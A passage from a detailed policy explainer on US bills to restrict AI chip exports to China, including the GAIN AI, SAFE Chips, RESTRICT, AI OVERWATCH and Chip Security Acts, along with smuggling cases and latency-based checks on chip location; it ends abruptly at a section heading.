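The Senate text may contain a drafting error. It waives licenses required under the national security section of the export regulations, but the main license requirement for AI chips is in the regional stability section, which the House bill cites.

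### Was there a shortage to fix?

Nvidia argued that there was no shortage of chips. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," it said in a statement to Tom's Hardware, reported in *Nvidia says we never deprive American customers*. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, agreed in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, who had said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

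Supporters quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told investors in August that "everything's sold out", including the H200. Nvidia later said this referred to renting chips in the cloud, not buying them, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Gregory Allen, who also works at CSIS, disagreed with Howell. He said Nvidia had had more willing buyers than chips since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for other customers.

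Nvidia also said that selling the H20 did not affect its supply of other products. That is plausible for the H20s already in stock after the April ban, because Nvidia could not turn them into Blackwells. It is less convincing for newly made chips, because the H20 uses the same components and factories as the chips Nvidia sells to Americans, as Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed out.

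The question is hard to settle from what Nvidia's customers say publicly. None of the leading AI companies had issued a formal statement on the bill, and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that AI companies were afraid to criticize Nvidia because "they can move you to the back of the line".

Americans for Responsible Innovation gave Nvidia a simpler answer, that if chips were plentiful, the company could serve its American customers and then sell to China, so the bill would cost it nothing. This is a good answer about the number of chips sold, but it overlooks what the procedure itself could cost Nvidia. Brookings argued that a Chinese buyer who could lose a deal at the last minute would probably offer less or go elsewhere. It also thought regulators would find it easy to second-guess a chipmaker's forecast once a shortage had appeared, even if a supplier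 had caused the shortage.

By late 2025 some large buyers were short of electricity rather than chips. Brookings quoted Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that for several years the company had been short of space or power more than chips. If the same was true across the industry, the first-refusal rule would have stopped few sales.

### Protectionism and lost markets

Howell mainly objected that the bill went beyond national security into protectionism. It would ration chips that Chinese companies could otherwise buy, including older models that he thought posed no threat, to benefit American customers. Supporters partly agreed. Warren, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, said in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that American startups should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Banks saw no conflict between protecting national security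 and giving American customers priority. He argued in *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), published by his office, that the way to beat China was to secure American dominance in AI first.

I think Howell was largely right about the November text, but that should worry China hawks as much as free traders. Once American demand was met, the bill would not have stopped Commerce from licensing Nvidia's best chip for China.

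Howell and Nvidia also warned of lost markets. Howell argued that less foreign revenue would mean less money for research, and quoted White House adviser David Sacks as saying that Huawei would fill purchase orders while American companies filled out forms. China provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and 24 percent of AMD's, according to the American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*, so AMD had more to lose. In a real shortage the immediate loss would be small, because American customers would buy the chips instead. The larger risk was that Chinese customers would switch to Huawei permanently.

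Nvidia compared the bill with Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and said it would restrict competition worldwide. Banks replied that the bill would not restrict exports to allies. The September amendment, unlike the November bills, gave Nvidia some grounds for the comparison because it required licenses for much of the world. Banks also told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Nvidia's opposition made him "very suspicious" (*Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*), which questions the company's motives but does not answer its arguments.

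### Did the H200 rule adopt the bill's principles?

Senator Jim Banks said in July 2026 that the administration had built the "core principles" of GAIN AI into its January rule on H200 sales (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). He was mostly right about supply, because the rule's conditions on American orders and factory capacity closely resemble the bill's, and the Bureau of Industry and Security likewise allows for "normal lead times".

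The rule, however, neither gives American customers a right of first refusal nor bans better terms for foreign buyers. The bill's public notice would have let American customers speak up before a sale. Without it, a startup waiting for chips may never learn that Nvidia has applied to sell them to China, so BIS has to find out about the delay some other way. The bill also required BIS to deny exporters who lack the certification, while the rule sets only a presumption of denial. BIS can also change its rule at any time.

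In one respect the rule is stricter, because the GAIN AI Act had nothing like its 50 percent cap on sales to China.

Banks seems to have thought the rule was not enough. In March 2026, two months after it took effect, he was still urging Congress to pass his bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026).

### The SAFE Chips Act

Sens. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act on December 4, 2025, with two more senators from each party. *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), from Ricketts's office, described the bill as writing the Trump administration's existing limits into law. Four days later Trump announced the H200 sales, which put the bill in conflict with his policy.

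The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would require Commerce to deny every license to export an advanced data center chip to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies from those countries, wherever they are located. The bill used the same TPP and density thresholds as the GAIN AI Act but raised the memory bandwidth limit from 1,400 to 4,100 gigabytes per second, apparently to exempt the H20.

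Commerce could not change these limits for 30 months. After that, it could loosen or tighten them with the approval of a majority of the End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that decides who goes on the Entity List. It would have to brief Congress 30 days in advance on how the change would affect Chinese AI companies and China's military. The ban had no expiry date, but the committee's members work for the president, so a president could probably have allowed sales of stronger chips after 30 months.

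### The RESTRICT Act

Rep. Gregory Meeks and 13 other House Democrats introduced the Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump's announcement. They meant it to block H200 sales to China, as Roy (2025) reported in *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *RESTRICT Act* (2025) proposed requiring Commerce to deny licenses to sell China any data center chip that was on the export control list on January 1, 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, or anything "substantially similar". The bill used that list instead of setting out performance limits. It also fixed the list of arms-embargoed countries at the same date, so the administration could not exempt a country by removing it from the list.

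The bill also had an exemption for American companies operating abroad. Unlike the GAIN AI Act, it did not require them to keep half of their computing power in the United States, but they had to guard against unauthorized remote access and check who their customers were.

The ban would expire after five years. After two years, Commerce could revise the definition of a covered chip if the change had "no adverse impact" on national security. It would have to consult the two congressional committees first, but they would have no vote. If the bill had become law in December 2025, Commerce could have tried to remove the H200 from the ban in December 2027.

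### What the bills would have done to three Nvidia chips

| Bill | H20 | H200 | Blackwell B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | License possible once American buyers have enough | Same | Same |
| SAFE Chips Act | Probably outside the ban | Denied | Denied |
| RESTRICT Act | Unclear | Denied | Denied |

The SAFE Chips Act didn't make clear whether the H20 would be allowed. It required the sum of a chip's memory bandwidth and link speed to be below 5,000 gigabytes per second, but didn't define link speed. Nvidia usually gives the H20's link speed as 900, which makes the sum 4,900. BIS's January rule also counts a chip's connection to its host computer, which adds about 128 and would put the H20 slightly over the limit. The bill's sponsors said they wanted to ban only chips more powerful than those already licensed, which suggests that they meant to allow the H20.

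How the RESTRICT Act would treat Nvidia's H20 chip depends on the words "substantially similar". The H20 was not on the control list in January 2025, but its total processing performance was only about 1 percent below the threshold. Commerce could have used that phrase to deny H20 licenses, or read it narrowly and kept approving them.

Either ban would have stopped every H200 sale that Commerce approved in 2026. Under the GAIN AI Act, the number of sales would have depended on how many American buyers were waiting for chips and how long a wait Commerce considered normal.

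## How would the AI OVERWATCH Act work?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the strongest AI chips to China and let the Commerce Department license weaker ones after giving Congress notice and formal assurances. The first version, H.R. 6875, which Rep. Brian Mast introduced on December 18, 2025, required the notice and assurances but had no ban. The Senate bill, S. 4456, which Sens. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced with four colleagues on April 30, 2026, includes both the ban and the licensing conditions. Lawmakers kept changing the terms, and by December 4 they had reportedly cleared a version for the annual defense bill, but it was not yet law.

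### Covered and restricted chips

S. 4456 puts data center chips into two classes. Selling a "covered integrated circuit" to a country of concern would first require a license and notice to Congress. A "restricted integrated circuit" is a stronger or newer covered chip, and Commerce would have to deny every license application for it.

A chip is covered if BIS lists it under 3A090 or 4A090, if it is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a listed product, or if it reaches any of these limits:

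- a TPP of 4,800
- a TPP of 2,400 and a performance density of 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 and a performance density of 3.2
- a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, a link speed of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two combined

BIS could widen this class by adding products to its list, but it could not narrow the class by removing a chip, because the numerical limits would still apply.

A covered chip is also restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its density is at least 21 and its TPP is at least 1,600. The threshold is much lower for chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, because any one of the first three limits in the list above is enough to ban them. Both classes exclude ordinary central processors and chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

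The table applies these tests to three Nvidia chips and two hypothetical chips that go on sale in 2027. One is an H200 at half speed, and the other is an exact copy of the H20.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered |
| H200 | 15,832 | about 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| Blackwell B200 | about 36,000 | Not needed | 8,000 | Restricted |
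| Half-speed H200, new in 2027 | 7,916 | about 9.7 | 4,800 | Restricted |
| Copy of the H20, new in 2027 | 2,368 | about 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered |

The H20 falls below all three processing limits, as it did under the 2023 rule. The act covers it only because its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second.

Oddly, Commerce could license the full H200, which Nvidia launched before 2026, but would have to refuse a newer chip with half its computing power. The rule for newer chips is presumably meant to stop Nvidia from designing another weakened chip for each new set of limits, as it did with the A800, the H800 and the H20. But it does not cover memory, so Nvidia could still bring out a chip like the H20, with modest computing power and very fast memory, and apply for licenses to sell it. Such a chip would be useful mainly for running finished models.

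S. 4456 does not define "first marketed". If Nvidia gave the H200 more memory and sold it under a new name, officials would have to decide whether it was an old chip or a new one. Their decision would determine whether a license was possible or certain to be denied.

### Which buyers the bill covers

The license requirement applies to any buyer that is located in a country of concern, has its headquarters there, or has a parent company headquartered there. A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia would count as a Chinese buyer. The Shanghai subsidiary of an American or German company apparently would too, since it is located in China.

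The list would permanently include China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add other countries under a US arms embargo but could not remove China. The Commerce Department could not approve a whole category of sales with a general license, so each sale would need its own application.

### What Commerce would have to certify

Suppose that Nvidia applies to sell H200s to Alibaba. The departments would review the application as they do now. If they wanted to approve it, BIS would then have to send House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking a copy of the application and the proposed license, with the number of chips, the end user and all the conditions. It would have to certify that:

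- enforceable mechanisms ensure that the buyer does not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities
- the sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including the supply of chips and their main components to Americans
- the sale will not harm America's technology leadership or its lead over China in installed computing power
- the sale will not harm national security

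BIS would attach its analysis for each certification, along with an assessment of how the sale would affect America's share of the world market in chips, models and cloud services. The Director of National Intelligence could add a dissenting assessment.

The first certification is the most demanding. BIS would have to state that the government has "no information" that the buyer has supported, supports or will support any of those capabilities, even indirectly. Officials probably could not sign that for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. H.R. 6875 did not require the "no information" statement, so officials could have relied more on the license conditions.

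The certification about computing power is also difficult, because any sale to China adds to Chinese computing power. With invented figures, suppose that American data centers hold the equivalent of 10 million H200s and Chinese ones 2 million:

- Before any sale: 10 ÷ 2 = 5 to 1
- After a sale of 4,000 chips, the number approved for BYD: 10 ÷ 2.004 ≈ 4.99 to 1
- After sales of 880,000 chips, roughly the number approved by May 2026: 10 ÷ 2.88 ≈ 3.5 to 1

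Read literally, the clause forbids even the BYD sale. An official who wanted to approve the sale could argue that a change of 0.01 is too small to matter, or that BYD would otherwise have installed Huawei chips. But BIS would certify each license separately, so it could repeat the same argument many times while the lead shrank to 3.5 to 1. Unlike the January rule, which has a 50 percent cap, S. 4456 does not cap total sales.

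S. 4456 is more lenient on supply than H.R. 6875. The earlier bill required a certification that there were enough major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet "the entirety of the demand" from Americans, which nobody could have signed truthfully during a shortage. FDD Action (2026), which endorsed S. 4456, still saw the supply certification as critical, arguing that American companies should not have to wait behind customers in countries of concern.

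Nobody outside government could easily challenge a doubtful certification. The bill would add its rules to ECRA, which limits judicial review, so a competitor or advocacy group would probably have no viable lawsuit. Congress, however, would have a signed statement and the analysis behind it, which committees could examine at a hearing.

### The 30-day wait

BIS could not issue the license until at least 30 days after the committees received the certifications. The wait would be 60 days for certifications received from July 10 to September 7, when Congress is often away. If the certifications arrived on July 9, BIS could issue the license on August 8, but if they arrived a day later, it would have to wait until September 8. An administration that wanted to avoid attention would therefore have a good reason to deliver them by July 9.

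S. 4456 gives Congress no vote during this wait. Members could object, ask questions or start work on an ordinary bill, but the license could still be issued on the 31st day.

Mast's versions go further. H.R. 6875 would forbid Commerce to issue the license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. Such resolutions would follow the Senate's fast procedure for arms sales and get priority on the House floor. In June 2026 Mast offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which keeps the joint resolution but is otherwise almost identical to S. 4456. The revised text has no fast procedure, so opponents in the Senate could filibuster a resolution.

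Even with a fast procedure, 30 days is very little time, because Congress must enact the resolution in that period, including any veto and override. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a measure. Both chambers would therefore have to pass the resolution in less than three weeks, and a president who waited until the last day to veto it would leave almost no time for an override. The June text also extends the summer wait to 60 days but leaves the period for the resolution at 30, which looks like a drafting oversight. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against the sale once the period ends, but it could no longer use the bill's own procedure.

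### Canceled licenses and the freeze on new ones

S. 4456 would cancel every existing license for covered chips on the day it became law, including the approvals for H200s and MI325Xs and any remaining H20 licenses. Chinese companies could keep the chips they had already received, but the bill has no exception for chips in transit or orders already paid for. The immediate loss to Nvidia might be small, since it had stopped shipping licensed H200s by November 2026.

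Commerce would then have to deny every new application within one business day until 14 days after it gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy would set out a government-wide plan for winning the AI race, recommend policy changes and estimate how many AI chips China can make. It would also have to cover two questions at the center of the dispute over H200 sales:

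- Would China reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones?
- How capable would Chinese AI be if it had only Chinese chips, made with Chinese equipment?

David Sacks defended the H200 sales largely by answering yes to the first question, and the strategy would include the government's written answer. H.R. 6875 assigned this assessment to the Director of National Intelligence. S. 4456 gives it to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department approved the sales, and has the intelligence director coordinate.

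The bill sets no deadline for the strategy and does not require Congress to approve it. An administration could therefore file a cursory strategy within weeks if it wanted to sell chips, or keep the freeze in place by never filing one.

Suppose the bill becomes law on December 20, 2026, and Commerce files the strategy on January 20, 2027. The freeze ends on February 3, and Nvidia applies that day to sell H200s. If officials take the 39 days the regulations allow for the first two stages of review, they finish on March 14. BIS sends the certifications to Congress at once and can issue the license on April 13. The new steps would have stopped sales for nearly four months even though everyone in the administration wanted the sales to go ahead.

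### The exemption for trusted American companies

Like the GAIN AI Act, the bill would let a "trusted United States person" send chips to its own data centers abroad without the usual license. The exemption would cover even restricted chips, so an approved American cloud company could install Blackwells in Malaysia. The company would have to keep ownership and control of the chips.

The conditions are similar to those in the GAIN AI Act. S. 4456 adds "robust know-your-customer standards", which H.R. 6875 lacked. These matter because a cloud company can keep full control of a chip while renting it to someone else. The bill leaves the details to BIS, which would have 90 days to ask for public input and write the regulations.

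S. 4456 also closed a gap in H.R. 6875, which allowed exempt shipments to any country not on its short list of countries of concern. The Senate bill excludes all arms-embargoed countries from the exemption. It also cites the regional stability section of the export regulations, which the Senate version of the GAIN AI Act had omitted.

### How the versions differ

| Version | Strongest chips | Other covered chips | Procedure for Congress to block a license |
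|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875, December 2025 | No outright ban | Three certifications, 30-day wait | Joint resolution, with a fast procedure |
| S. 4456, April 2026 | Ban with no end date | Four certifications, wait of 30 days or 60 in summer | None |
| Mast amendment, June 2026 | Same as S. 4456 | Same as S. 4456 | Joint resolution, without a fast procedure |
| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | 18-month ban | Certifications on supply, factory capacity, end users and remote access | None reported |
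| Version cleared in December 2026 | Ban of at least 18 months | Reportedly little changed | None reported |

The House did not adopt Mast's language. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the defense bill the House passed had no comparable chip provisions, so the negotiators worked from the Senate's version.

That version appears to be weaker on H200 sales than S. 4456. The July summary from Senator Jim Banks's office describes a certification that exports would not violate *existing* controls on end users. Commerce could probably sign that for Tencent or Alibaba, because BIS had put neither company on its Entity List or its list of military end users. The summary does not mention the "no information" statement or the certification about America's lead in computing power, the two clauses most likely to prevent H200 licenses. It also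 does not mention the cancellation of existing licenses or the freeze. If senators removed all four, the bill would do much less to stop the sales that prompted it.

### Is the ban permanent?

The ban in S. 4456 has no end date, but Commerce could change its technical limits starting 24 months after filing the strategy. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a reposted July news item, said the Senate's version shortened the ban "from two years to 18 months". S. 4456 contains no two-year ban, so the "two years" may be the 24 months during which Commerce cannot change the limits. If so, the 18 months might be a shorter version of that period, and the ban would continue afterward until Commerce loosened it.

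In its summary, Banks's office describes a prohibition that the bill "extends" for 18 months, which suggests an expiry date. Eastland reported on December 4 that the cleared version would block Blackwell-class chips for "at least" 18 months, which is consistent with the prohibition either expiring or continuing after that. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so it was still unclear whether the prohibition would expire.

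The two readings lead to different results if officials do nothing. If the ban had an expiry date and became law on December 20, 2026, it would lapse on June 20, 2028. BIS's own presumption of denial would still apply to Blackwell sales, but the president could have BIS remove it. If only the limits were fixed, the ban would stay until Commerce completed the steps in S. 4456: consult the two committees, update the strategy, find no harm to national security and win a majority vote on the interagency Operating Committee.

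Cutting the period from 24 months to 18 could also determine which president makes the change. If Commerce filed the strategy on January 20, 2027, a 24-month period would end on January 20, 2029, the day Trump leaves office. An 18-month period would end on July 20, 2028.

The cleared version also has a clause against Chinese companies remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centers. S. 4456 would not have stopped such rentals, because the data center's owner receives the chips and the Chinese customer only uses them. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on the subject, although the administration had not endorsed the bill by November 11. According to Eastland, Sen. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supports the language. The final wording will also determine whether the clause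 bans the rentals, requires a license for them or only adds a certification.

### Does the bill take the decision away from the president?

Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, attacked the bill in January 2026 for taking control of chip exports from him and giving Congress a veto. She warned that Democrats could use it to approve sales to China or delay Trump's efforts to block them, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mast replied that this "isn't a serious argument" and called it Nvidia's lobbying material.

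The bill's text is a better answer than the one Mast gave. No version lets Congress approve a sale that Commerce has refused. The certifications and the waiting period apply only when Commerce intends to approve a license, and it could still deny any license immediately. The president could veto even the joint resolution in Mast's versions.

Loomer was right that the president would lose some control, and the later versions with a ban would take away more than the one she criticized. Supporters say these versions only write Trump's own policy into law, since he has repeatedly opposed selling Blackwells to China. But he can change his policy, which makes it more useful to him than a law, especially in a negotiation. Lawmakers wanted a law because he could not change it, having watched him restrict the H20 in April 2025 and release it in July.

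### Delay and outdated limits

A 30-day wait would have made little difference to H200 sales in 2026, because deliveries picked up only after Beijing granted its own import licenses that summer. The wait could matter more to a buyer choosing between Nvidia and Huawei, and officials would need time to prepare the certifications. Nvidia and AMD have asked for changes to the bill, and industry officials said chip companies would find some of the legislation hard to implement, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which summarizes a Politico report. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress should leave such measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

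The fixed limits are a more serious problem, because they would become stricter as chips improve. S. 4456 would let Commerce license chips with a TPP of up to just under 21,000 today, but chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more would qualify only if they were on the market by January 1, 2026. Manufacturers will eventually stop making those older chips, and Nvidia is already selling Vera Rubin, two generations after the H200. Every chip still in production with a TPP of 4,800 or more would then be banned, so the practical ceiling would fall by more than three-quarters without any new decision by Congress or Commerce.

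Supporters of tighter controls may welcome this. They can also point out that Commerce could revise the limits later, and that a committee vote would keep any one department from loosening them alone. The vote is a modest safeguard, because all the departments on the committee report to the president.

Fixed limits are less of an obstacle to tightening controls. Commerce would have to wait 24 months to add another chip to the restricted class, but until then it could use its existing powers to refuse licenses for that chip.

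### No emergency waiver

The arms sales law lets a president skip congressional review in an emergency, as the Trump administration did in 2019 to send weapons to the Gulf. S. 4456 has no such clause, so a president could not shorten the 30-day wait or allow any restricted chips into China, whatever the reason.

Under the act, a foreign carmaker could not buy restricted chips for a data center in Shanghai, and the exemption for trusted American companies does not extend to China. A president also could not offer Blackwells in exchange for something urgent, such as rare-earth minerals during a shortage. It is harder to imagine an emergency that would require the United States to send China Blackwells within a month.

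Supporters would answer that the 2019 emergency shows how a president can use a waiver to bypass the review, a point Khawam's proposal also implies. Congress could write a narrow exception for foreign companies' own data centers or for replacement parts without giving the president a general waiver.

### Business secrets

Chipmakers also have reason to worry about how much they would have to disclose. The committees would receive each application in full, including the customer, the quantity and the license conditions. If a rival such as AMD learned that Alibaba was about to buy 75,000 H200s, it could make a competing offer during the 30-day wait.

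ECRA's confidentiality rules would probably apply to these files, and the committees' leaders can already request license applications. Under the bill, they would receive every application before the sale, when a leak could do the most damage. To limit the risk, Mast's June text would allow a joint resolution to name only the chips, their quantity and the end user. Those are among the details a competitor would most like to know, but the resolution would omit prices and the remaining license terms.

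The limit applies only to the resolution. A committee could still vote to publish the rest, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did with the H200 license records in November 2026.

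## How would Congress stop smuggling and remote use of chips?

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip can pay someone to smuggle one into China, or rent one abroad over the internet. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills reportedly cleared for the annual defense bill on December 4, 2026, would tackle smuggling by requiring ways to check where exported chips are. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but is not yet law, would let the Commerce Department control rentals. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule on rentals under its existing powers.

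### How many chips do smugglers take to China?

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to work from indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

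In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved. Assuming each chip cost $60,000 including its share of a server, that would be about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year at the same pace. This is within the range that Grunewald and Fist gave for 2024, but it leaves out any deals the reporters did not find.

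By May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for legal sale to Chinese buyers, about six times the median estimate of the number smuggled. But smugglers can supply the newer Blackwell chips, which Commerce does not license for China.

Prosecutions provide firmer evidence of smuggling, but they cover fewer chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to prosecutors, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, and workers replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand. The Justice Department announced the plea on December 8, 2025, the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

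In a much larger case, intermediaries allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the California manufacturer Super Micro Computer to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*. Prosecutors said in March 2026 that the defendants had set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. By November 17, 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations, the Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with Commerce. The statement put the alleged value of the chips in those cases alone in the billions of dollars.

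### What is known about Megaspeed?

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from the company's founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. That figure does not measure how much of the hardware reached China.

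Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments' joint statement announced no charges and did not identify the chips or regulations involved, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) pointed out.

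On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List. BIS can list a company without proving a crime if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | US authorities suspect it | No charges announced, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful |
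| Megaspeed acted against US security or foreign policy interests | BIS, in its Entity List decision | Formal finding, without a trial |
| Commerce gave up the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents | *The New York Times* | Commerce says it followed proper procedure |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Some US officials | Other officials doubt the evidence, and China calls the claim groundless |

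Apex Enterprise Solutions, another of the listed firms, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. The arrangement does not show that any chips went to China, because Alibaba could have been paying to use chips that stayed in Malaysia, which would raise a different legal question.

The listing came 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had supported the listing for several months, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. The article also cites a *Financial Times* report that Commerce had delayed it. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory all its chips. If the firm finds them all in the data centers where they should be, the smuggling allegation will be much weaker.

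### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The act would give the government a routine way to check whether exported chips are still where they should be. Sen. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version in May 2025, which gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification for exported AI chips. Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a slower and more flexible version in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defense bill. The final text was not yet public on December 4, but Eastland reported that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three chip bills.

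Under the June text, Commerce would start with a study of possible methods, their costs and incentives for companies to adopt them. These would be the deadlines if the bill became law on December 20, 2026:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What Commerce must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Begin the study | December 20, 2026 |
| 210 days | Report to Congress and recommend methods | July 18, 2027 |
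| 270 days | Propose a rule | September 16, 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule | December 20, 2027 |
| Two years, then yearly for three more | Consider improvements | From December 20, 2028 |

The rule would apply to data center chips sent to any foreign country, including allies. Each would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to an arms-embargoed country. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The text permits:

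- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of them or another company that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

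Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept an attestation from Microsoft for a data center in Malaysia but require inspections and signal checks at a company like Megaspeed. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, an inspector would have to test the servers as well as count them.

The Standard described the bill as requiring chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect diversion. The June text is weaker, because under it the rule only "may" include a duty to report when a mechanism cannot confirm a chip's status. Commerce could still keep its own record of where every covered chip abroad is and who uses it, and require companies to supply the information.

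The bill would exempt chips inside the United States, which leaves a gap for smugglers who buy chips from American dealers and export them under false labels, as Hsu's group did. They would not tell anyone that the chips were leaving, so nobody would install a mechanism. A chipmaker could close much of this gap by including the same software in every chip it sells, but the bill would not require this.

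### The waiver and the limits on tracking

Commerce could waive any of the requirements after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. It would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips that the rule does not cover. The waiver is mainly for a situation in which buyers can easily get untracked chips from a Chinese maker such as Huawei. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, but would not vote on the waiver.

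The act also includes a promise to the industry that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. The same applies to physical changes to the hardware for location checks. These clauses only rule out reading the act as an order to impose such features, though supporters often describe them as bans. Another clause preserves the department's powers under other laws.

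Outsiders would have trouble making Commerce write a strong rule. The bill repeatedly calls for "robust" public consultation, but it also applies the Export Control Reform Act's (ECRA) exemption from judicial review. The rule only has to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, and only to the extent that Commerce's own recommendations support them. A reluctant department could therefore rely largely on inventories and attestations.

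### How does timing a signal locate a chip?

No signal can travel faster than light. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply, the result sets an upper limit on the distance between them:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometers per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 in optical fiber. For a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds:

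- At the speed of light: 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km
- In fiber: 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment adds delay. Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest large Chinese city, Sanya on the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so even a signal traveling at the speed of light would need 13 milliseconds for the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Sanya or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

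A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the reply can't travel faster than light. The check also requires proof that the reply came from the right chip, which the chip can provide by signing the reply with a secret key stored inside it. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could reply in place of a chip in Shanghai.

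A slow reply is much harder to interpret. The cause could be smuggling, a busy network or a badly placed server. A 60-millisecond reply means only that the chip is within 9,000 kilometers of the server, and from almost anywhere in East Asia that range covers both Singapore and most of China. It is also difficult to confirm that a chip near China is outside the country. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the border, so a server there would need a reply in under 1 millisecond to rule out China. A chip disconnected from the internet will not reply at all. Officials would then have a reason to inspect the site but would not know where the chip went.

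### Is tracking feasible?

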